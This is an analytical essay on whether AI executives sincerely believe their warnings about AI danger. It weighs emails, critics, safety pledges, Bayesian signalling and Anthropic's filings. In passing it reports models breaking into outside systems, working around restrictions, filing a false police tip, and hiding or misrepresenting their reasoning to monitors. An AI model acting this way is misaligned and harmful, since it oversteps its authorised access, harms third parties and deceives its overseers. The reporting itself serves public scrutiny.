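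So the founders were as worried in private as in public, and in private they were franker about their reasons for openness. They also distrusted one another. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they wouldn't give him enough control to become a dictator over human-level AI. In the same email they asked Altman whether building such AI was his main motive. Meanwhile, Brockman was asking himself in a private journal what would get him to $1 billion.

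Brockman's journal doesn't contradict the emails, because a person can fear a technology and still hope to get rich from it. The messages do show that the founders weren't thinking only about humanity's safety. But most of the best-known messages date from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI's leaders had far less to lose by slowing down.

### From early belief to present belief

Someone who feared AI in 2013 may no longer fear it, or may have changed the belief to suit a new job. The most profitable belief for an AI executive is that AI is extremely dangerous and that his own company should build it anyway. Amodei feared a race in 2017, and four years later he founded another competitor. The 2013 transcript supports the sincerity of his fear, but it can't show whether he came honestly to the belief that his own company should build AI.

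Many of his friends were reluctant to challenge him on it. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments for building AI in order to make it safe, but almost never called out companies for misusing those arguments. According to the essay, the community hardly criticised AI companies at all until recently.

Altman's record suggests that he moved from warning toward reassurance. His public statements became calmer as OpenAI grew, and in 2023 he left extinction out of the dangers he listed for Congress. Whatever he believed, reassurance seems to have benefited OpenAI more than fear did for a while.

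There is better evidence about what people in the industry believe now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that," he wrote. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, executives understate their fear in public, which is the opposite of the exaggeration they are accused of.

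More than a thousand employees also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that warned of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond human ability to understand or control it. Their judgments are not independent, because people who think AI will decide humanity's future are unusually keen to work on it, and many of the signers had read the same arguments before they applied. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. The same is true of people who resign in alarm, since employees who leave for ordinary reasons rarely make the news.

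Outsiders also cannot judge sincerity by watching someone speak. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023 and told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". A little over a year later, after watching how OpenAI behaved, Marcus wrote in the *Guardian* that he and the Senate had probably been played.

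### Sincere but mistaken

People can believe a warning for years, give up money for it, repeat it in private and still be wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that the fear of superintelligence is a mistake, and their argument does not depend on executives being dishonest. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories needed about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and governments will take much longer to rebuild their work around it, which leaves time to notice and correct problems.

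Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Even a very capable program can do harm only through the access it has, so its owners can protect themselves with restricted permissions, monitoring and audits, even if they are unsure of its goals. They doubt the old story of a machine that destroys the world by following an instruction too literally, because such a machine would fail at small tasks first and nobody would trust it with a large one.

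In an earlier essay they criticised percentages like Hubinger's, arguing that there are no past cases to estimate from. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI catastrophe. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers, however sincerely people offer them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about percentages is persuasive, and it counts equally against Huang's estimate of zero. Their argument about slow adoption has a gap, because AI companies use their own models to build better ones and don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI. The break-in at Hugging Face is also a problem for relying on ordinary security, since the agents got out of a sealed environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in calls for better security, and that the agents did little damage.

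Marcus reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence for a different reason. He thinks language models are too unreliable to achieve it just by getting bigger, but that unreliable AI could still cause a disaster if people connect it to important systems. He signed the 2023 pause letter for that reason. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in 2022, a year before GPT-4, and AI has improved enormously since. Marcus argues that much of the improvement came from adding the conventional programming tools he had recommended. Even if he is right, any danger from more capable AI doesn't depend on which technique produced it.

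In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics offer no standard argument for them to answer and, as the title implies, that no evidence could prove those critics wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the matter. Their complaint has some force, because predictions about superintelligence are hard to test before anyone builds it, but that is also true of predictions that it will be safe.

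Much of the disagreement between sincere people is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts rated the risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI about five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Most outside experts have expected slower progress than the companies do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

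The median expert on that panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. By September 2026, less than a year after the study appeared, AI had produced a proof for one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. This favors the views of people inside the companies on the speed of progress, although one early success doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for it, and proving a theorem is very different from causing a catastrophe.

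## The view that companies understate the danger

Some critics accuse AI companies of playing down accidents involving their models. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do so, since accidents bring lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. An executive can sincerely fear what AI may become and still keep quiet about his own company's recent accidents.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

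Critics who think AI companies understate the danger often compare them with cigarette makers and oil companies. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met at a New York hotel to plan a response. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. For decades they paid for work that made the harm from smoking seem uncertain, while their own scientists and lawyers privately accepted much of the evidence. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product".

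Exxon likewise funded groups that disputed climate science, and it ran newspaper ads calling the science too uncertain to act on. At the same time, its own scientists were accurately forecasting global warming.

AI companies resemble these firms in some ways. They hold most of the evidence about their own models, decide how much of it outsiders see, and could lose a lot of money if governments became alarmed.

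The comparison with tobacco companies is much weaker on what the companies know. Tobacco scientists had evidence from animal experiments and death rates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. AI companies therefore have no comparable findings to hide. Altman and Amodei also signed a public statement ranking AI with nuclear war, and no tobacco executive did the same for cigarettes.

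The charge that companies understate the danger is more plausible when it is about particular facts, such as accidents, bad test results and weak safeguards. AI companies don't need to manufacture doubt, as the tobacco companies did, because so much about the danger is uncertain. An executive can truthfully call the science unsettled, which makes stalling harder to spot.

### What employees could not say

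Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign the promise that Kokotajlo refused to sign, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in *Vox* a few days after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI dropped the terms, released former employees from them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

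In July 2024, one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism of the company, though never under threat of losing shares, and said Anthropic would not enforce them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The signers wrote that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and have only weak obligations to inform governments. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the signers' concerns involved legal activity. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and an independent body,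 and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Kokotajlo, one of the signers, also told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this safety lapse, then confirmed it after the article came out. Nobody seems to have been harmed.

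If most people who left OpenAI in earlier years said nothing alarming, that is weak evidence that they had nothing alarming to say, because under their contracts speaking out could have cost some of them most of their savings. The contracts don't show that OpenAI had a terrible finding to hide, since many ordinary companies also dislike criticism from former staff.

### Accidents and explanations

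By 2026 the companies were often publishing accounts of their own failures, so the dispute shifted toward how they described those failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be in a sealed simulation, but a faulty set-up had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise.

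This explanation was comforting because a company can fix a faulty set-up far more easily than a model's character. Anthropic also gave it in a letter to Congress, writing that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back. When Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of Anthropic's failings, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

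In September Anthropic published a longer analysis withdrawing the reassuring explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents with the evidence changed. One model continued its harmful actions even when they strengthened the evidence that its targets were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. They also said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and admitted that the company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

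The same analysis disclosed a fourth break-in. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

The letter to Congress is the clearest example of Anthropic understating a danger, because it gave lawmakers a reassuring conclusion that the company's own researchers could not support. But Anthropic corrected its public account within six weeks, using evidence that made its products look worse, whereas the cigarette companies resisted doing so for decades.

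A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder set of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also suspended live internet access for its internal tests. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, saying that they had asked not to be named and that it didn't want to expose weaknesses in their systems.

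The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the force that had received a made-up tip about an unsolved murder from a Claude model through their public website. They said Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the tip to 18 July, when Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Although the site had marked the tip as spam, the police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

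How bad the delay looks depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If its staff found it in late September, they monitored their own model poorly but reported the tip quickly. If they found it in July, they kept quiet for eleven weeks. The first possibility isn't much more reassuring, because a company that overlooks what its models do can mislead the public without hiding anything.

### What outside reviewers could see

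Every few months Anthropic publishes an assessment of how dangerous its models are, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a safeguard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with alarming disclosures that it didn't have to make.

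METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

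The reviewers had read a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the concealment charge better than anything in the Philadelphia case, because here the private evidence did look worse than the public evidence. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, and it allowed the criticism to appear without redactions.

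METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up research would help other developers move faster too. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same, and readers can't tell which motive applies without seeing the evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

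A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

Outsiders still see only what a company chooses to show them. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A day later Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the summer's break-ins, with wide access to its records and staff. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason to stay on good terms with them, so METR's blunt criticism deserves more weight and its agreement that risk was low deserves slightly less.

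### The models nobody outside has seen

Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the companies told Axios about models that staff had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Employees were arguing over whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought that their bosses no longer understood how serious the problem was.

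Staff complaints that bosses put profit first are poor advertising for a company, though a suspicious reader could still see them as the best advertisement yet. The larger problem is that the sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can examine the models. Mills also notes that leaders of both companies had already spoken publicly about these risks, so the news was mainly how bad employees thought the situation had become.

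METR's agreement that risk was low is consistent with what these employees said. METR was judging the models of July. It agreed mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company denied what the employees described.

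### Executives who reassure

Most of the technology industry's leaders have never warned about extinction. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed public statements by the heads of the world's most valuable companies, nine of the top ten being technology firms. He found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a giant technology company who had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. When a television interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Of the others, Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning, telling an interviewer that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology.

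Lovely argued that if frightening people served big technology companies, their bosses would do much more of it. This is a good argument against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger. It is weaker against the charge that a few young companies exaggerate, because in 2023 OpenAI still needed money and attention. Microsoft and Apple had plenty of both, and talk of extinction would have brought them little except scrutiny from regulators.

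The finding also shows that companies can profit from reassurance. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. During that time, Jensen Huang told the *New Yorker* that he had never worried about AI, because he knew how it worked and it was "no different than how microwaves work". But he also said at a public event that no AI should be able to learn without a human involved, which seems inconsistent with that comparison. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should be equally skeptical of Huang's claim that the chance of doom is zero.

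According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to try to get him to tone down his warnings about AI, and had Facebook researchers there to back up his case. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. Zuckerberg also reassured the public himself, and in 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

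The meeting uncomfortably resembles the one the tobacco bosses held at their hotel, but Zuckerberg seems to have been trying to quiet a warning he thought was nonsense rather than hide a harm he knew about. His later statements were more careful. He once said that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to existential risk, which people can at least check. In July 2025, while announcing that Meta would build superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns.

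Altman moved away from warnings about AI risk for several years. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only specific downside in it was upheaval in the job market. When a Fox News interviewer asked what would happen if AI became smarter than its users, he replied that the internet and society were already smarter than any one person and people were good at living with such things. By September 2026 he was calling for caution again.

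A cynic could say that Altman voiced fear to help raise money from Musk, sounded calm once regulators had begun to notice OpenAI, and returned to alarm when the company's agents had made calm look foolish. But he may also have relaxed because ChatGPT mostly did as people asked, and then worried again for good reason. Lovely guessed that Altman believed his 2015 warnings, and that investors, lawyers and regulators later gave him reasons to tone them down. Amodei showed a little of the same tendency in October 2024, when he published a 14,000-word essay on the good that AI could do, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer".

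Altman warned less about AI between 2023 and 2025, even as he had more of it to sell. If warnings were mainly a way to sell AI, we would expect him to have warned more.

### Exaggerating the future and understating the present

AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate future danger and understate present failures. A warning about a model that doesn't exist yet creates no victim who can sue, and it implies that the company is ahead of its rivals. An admission about a model already in use involves specific dates, actual damage and police who are angry with the company. This pattern can arise without anyone planning it, because safety researchers and chief executives write the essays about the future, while lawyers review the letters to Congress about recent events.

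A company can exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe and also conceal its own accidents. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 2% and the chief executive says 10%, and that the company's models broke into six outside systems last summer but it reported only four. A critic who discovers the two unreported break-ins would be wrong to conclude that the chance of catastrophe must be well above 10%, because undercounting accidents doesn't make the executive's forecast too low.

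It is easier to document that companies understate danger than that they exaggerate future danger. Anthropic's letter and Microsoft's denial about India are understatements that someone could check against events. Nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe this way, so the case for exaggeration still depends mostly on the companies' motives.

A company that exaggerated future risks and played down current ones would volunteer frightening forecasts but release the facts about its accidents late, softened or under pressure. Anthropic partly fits this description. Its first explanation of the break-ins was too favorable to its models, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about a July tip until October. But no outsider forced Anthropic to disclose the fourth break-in or publish the analysis showing that its first explanation was wrong.

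Coxon suspected that executives also tone down their fears about the future. METR's reviews don't settle that, because they assess current models, not what Amodei or Altman privately expect from the next ones.

The tobacco industry's internal memos became public mainly through leaks and lawsuits, decades after they were written. AI companies' internal records may come out sooner, now that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The most useful records would show when an engineer first noticed each accident and whom they told, and would include the first draft of the public explanation.

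## Do the companies act as if they believed their warnings?

Until those records come out, the best evidence of what AI executives believe about future danger is what their companies do when acting on that belief would require a sacrifice. This evidence is easy to misread, because an apparent sacrifice may have been very small, and a company that honestly fears AI may still fight a law or break a promise.

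### What talk and sacrifice can reveal

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk from a speaker who knows more than the listener and also wants something. They found that how much the listener can learn depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100. The government considers every number equally likely and wants its response to match the danger exactly, while the company always wants a response 10 points stronger. The company can't credibly report an exact number, because the government knows it would gain by exaggerating. It can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 30. If the company says "below", the government sets its response at 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the government sets its response at 65. When the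 danger is exactly 30, the company would like a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has nothing to gain by lying when the danger is higher or lower. If the company wanted a response at least 25 points stronger than the government did, it couldn't credibly tell the government anything about the danger.

A free warning therefore has some value as evidence, but less of it the more the company gains from alarm.

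Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act can persuade people when words can't. Suppose employers can't tell able applicants from the rest, and pay graduates an extra $100,000 over a career. If a degree costs an able student $60,000 in money and effort but costs a less able student $140,000, only able students will get one. Employers can then use degrees to identify able applicants, even if the students learned nothing useful. The signal works because the costs differ. If a degree cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

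The size of an AI company's sacrifice matters less than whether a company only pretending to be afraid would also have made it, because a cynical company might willingly spend $100 million to look responsible.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence of different strengths. In its odds form, one starts with the odds that a company believes its warning, then multiplies them by how many times as likely each piece of evidence is from a believer as from a pretender:

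odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence from a believer ÷ chance of it from a pretender)

The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Evidence, in order | Times as likely from a believer | Odds of belief | Probability of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A public warning | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| A costly act | 10 | 15 to 1 | about 94% |
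| Lobbying against safety rules | 0.5 | 7.5 to 1 | about 88% |

The company's sacrifice has by far the largest effect on the estimate, so the answer depends heavily on how much the company really gave up. A factor of ten is right if half of all believers would make such a sacrifice but only 5% of pretenders would. If 25% of pretenders would also make it, for the publicity, the factor drops to two and the final probability is 60%, the same as after the warning alone.

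The result also depends on the starting estimate. A skeptic who initially gave the company a 10% chance of being sincere, and who accepted every factor in the table, would end at about 45%. Two reasonable people can therefore watch the same company for a year and still disagree about whether it is sincere.

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose ten executives at one company repeat a warning that their communications staff wrote, and a listener who starts at even odds that the company is sincere multiplies those odds by 1.5 each time. The odds rise to about 58 to 1, a probability above 98%, although the listener learned nothing after the first executive spoke. The same mistake can make a company look worse than it is. If it sends one policy memo to legislators in three states, a critic would be wrong to halve the odds three times.

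A company's warnings and actions can also be partly dependent as evidence of its sincerity. A company that has warned loudly for years may have to make a sacrifice to avoid looking ridiculous, whatever it believes. That sacrifice is then weaker evidence of sincerity than the same sacrifice by a company that had kept quiet, because past warnings make even an insincere company more likely to act.

### The six-week delay

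Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is an obvious candidate for a costly act. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the run would start in January instead of November.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep finding improvements and put many of them into the model when training starts.

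Lifland thinks the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in research could matter more, if the company keeps it up as AI takes over AI research. He expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

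Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. They also point out that Amodei wrote in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two", several times the delay from even a 60-day wait.

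Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, originally compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decided that this was too generous and that slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison.

These are good criticisms of the delay as a safety measure, but a delay that does little for safety can still be expensive for Anthropic, and that expense bears on its sincerity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, which is a guess, the delay costs Anthropic almost $800 million in revenue. The company had $131 billion on hand, but few firms would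 give up that much revenue for the sake of an essay.

There are still several reasons to discount the delay. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, and large engineering projects often start late for ordinary reasons. Mills reported that Anthropic has also admitted to investors that it underestimated its need for computing power, and a company short of chips may find it convenient to postpone a training run. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking for new laws, where it was useful as a show of good faith, and the company's shares rose that morning.

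But a newly listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its next product. The delay also went a little beyond what Anthropic had led people to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's share-offering papers that the company would let in outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from improving the models to safety work. That move is harder to explain by a shortage of chips.

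It seems fairer to assume that someone who believes the warnings is two or three times as likely to act this way as someone who doesn't, rather than ten times. If it is three times and we start from even odds, the warning and the act together would put the chance that Anthropic's leaders are sincere at about 82%.

Anthropic has faced more visible consequences for standing by a different principle. In February 2026 Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.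 Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose customers however the dispute ends.

The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose business over how people use Claude. It is much weaker evidence that they fear AI could cause human extinction, because someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy could still object to mass surveillance.

### What Anthropic told investors

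Anthropic filed its share-offering papers on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public.

Much of this was ordinary, such as the risk of losing key staff. But Anthropic also wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people at the company share this concern. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment as a result. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

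The State of AI argues that these statements deserve more weight than interviews. For years, it says, talking about existential risk had no downside for Anthropic and set it apart from competitors, but a prospectus is a legal representation to people deciding whether to buy shares. Under American law, those buyers can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission without proving that it meant to deceive them.

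However, the threat of a lawsuit mostly pushes companies to disclose more risks. Shareholders would have a strong case if Anthropic left out a danger that then ruined the company, but nobody is likely to sue because it warned of a human extinction that never happened. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include a remote catastrophe whether or not the executives worry about it.

Regulators have tried to discourage such padding, but this doesn't seem to have worked very well. Their rule, which FindLaw reproduces, asks companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky and to put generic ones at the end under a separate heading. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023) describes an early review of 88 companies which found that their risk sections were getting longer after regulators revised the rule in 2020. JD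 Supra's *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era* still warns lawyers against a "kitchen sink" approach that buries real risks among highly unlikely ones.

However, company reports don't routinely warn about losing control of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Nearly a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Anthropic wasn't in the sample because it wasn't yet listed, but the results suggest that large AI developers can leave misalignment out of their reports and that most do.

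Anthropic could hardly do the same after years of public warnings, so the filing adds very little evidence for someone who has already taken those warnings into account.

The filing's statements about the past are better evidence than its statements about what might happen. It discloses the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, including one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened a person's personal information. A company can't protect itself by describing such events as possibilities, because American courts have let investors sue companies that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had happened.

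Some readers found the prospectus too calm. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic was more alarming in its essays than in a document that could get it sued, as someone who thinks the essays are hype would expect. But a prospectus is meant to tell buyers about risks to their money, and extinction is an odd subject for one. For that reason, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to everybody else.

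### Promises kept and broken

Safety pledges are cheap on the day a company makes them. They become informative later, when keeping them gets expensive.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learn how to control superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the work. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI secured later. If the company's total had quadrupled by the end of the four years, the promised amount would have been 5% of it.

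The team apparently never came close to getting even that. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, *Fortune* cited several unnamed sources who said managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing time. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

This counts against the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders more than most evidence does. The company already had the money, it didn't need any competitor to agree, and the purpose was to prevent the catastrophe its leaders had warned of two months earlier. Some of them may still have been worried. ChatGPT had become a huge success, every product team wanted the same chips, and managers often neglect distant dangers even when they believe in them.

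Anthropic's main pledge was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, attached safeguards to each, and promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. It kept part of this pledge in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against helping people make biological weapons, even though it wasn't sure the model was dangerous enough to need them. But days earlier it had narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

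In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to bind the company alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports, and it has done so.

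The old promise was credible because a company that expected to race regardless would have been unwise to make it. Anthropic gave up much of that credibility when it replaced the promise with a judgment by its own leaders. But a sincere company that had concluded that stopping alone was useless would give the same reason Kaplan gave, so the change counts only moderately against Anthropic. It does make the company's later use of the policy less impressive. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answered Coxon's resignation by pointing to this policy, among other things, as setting out when to slow development.

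Other companies have loosened their promises for similar reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its major models, but it published the details for Gemini 2.5 Pro only weeks after releasing the model in March 2025.

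Anthropic has done better on Amodei's September 2026 promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei says in his second essay that the work has begun. The company kept that promise within three months, even though the evaluators might embarrass it.

### Lobbying and political money

When companies lobby, they often speak privately and about specific rules, so lobbying can reveal preferences that interviews don't.

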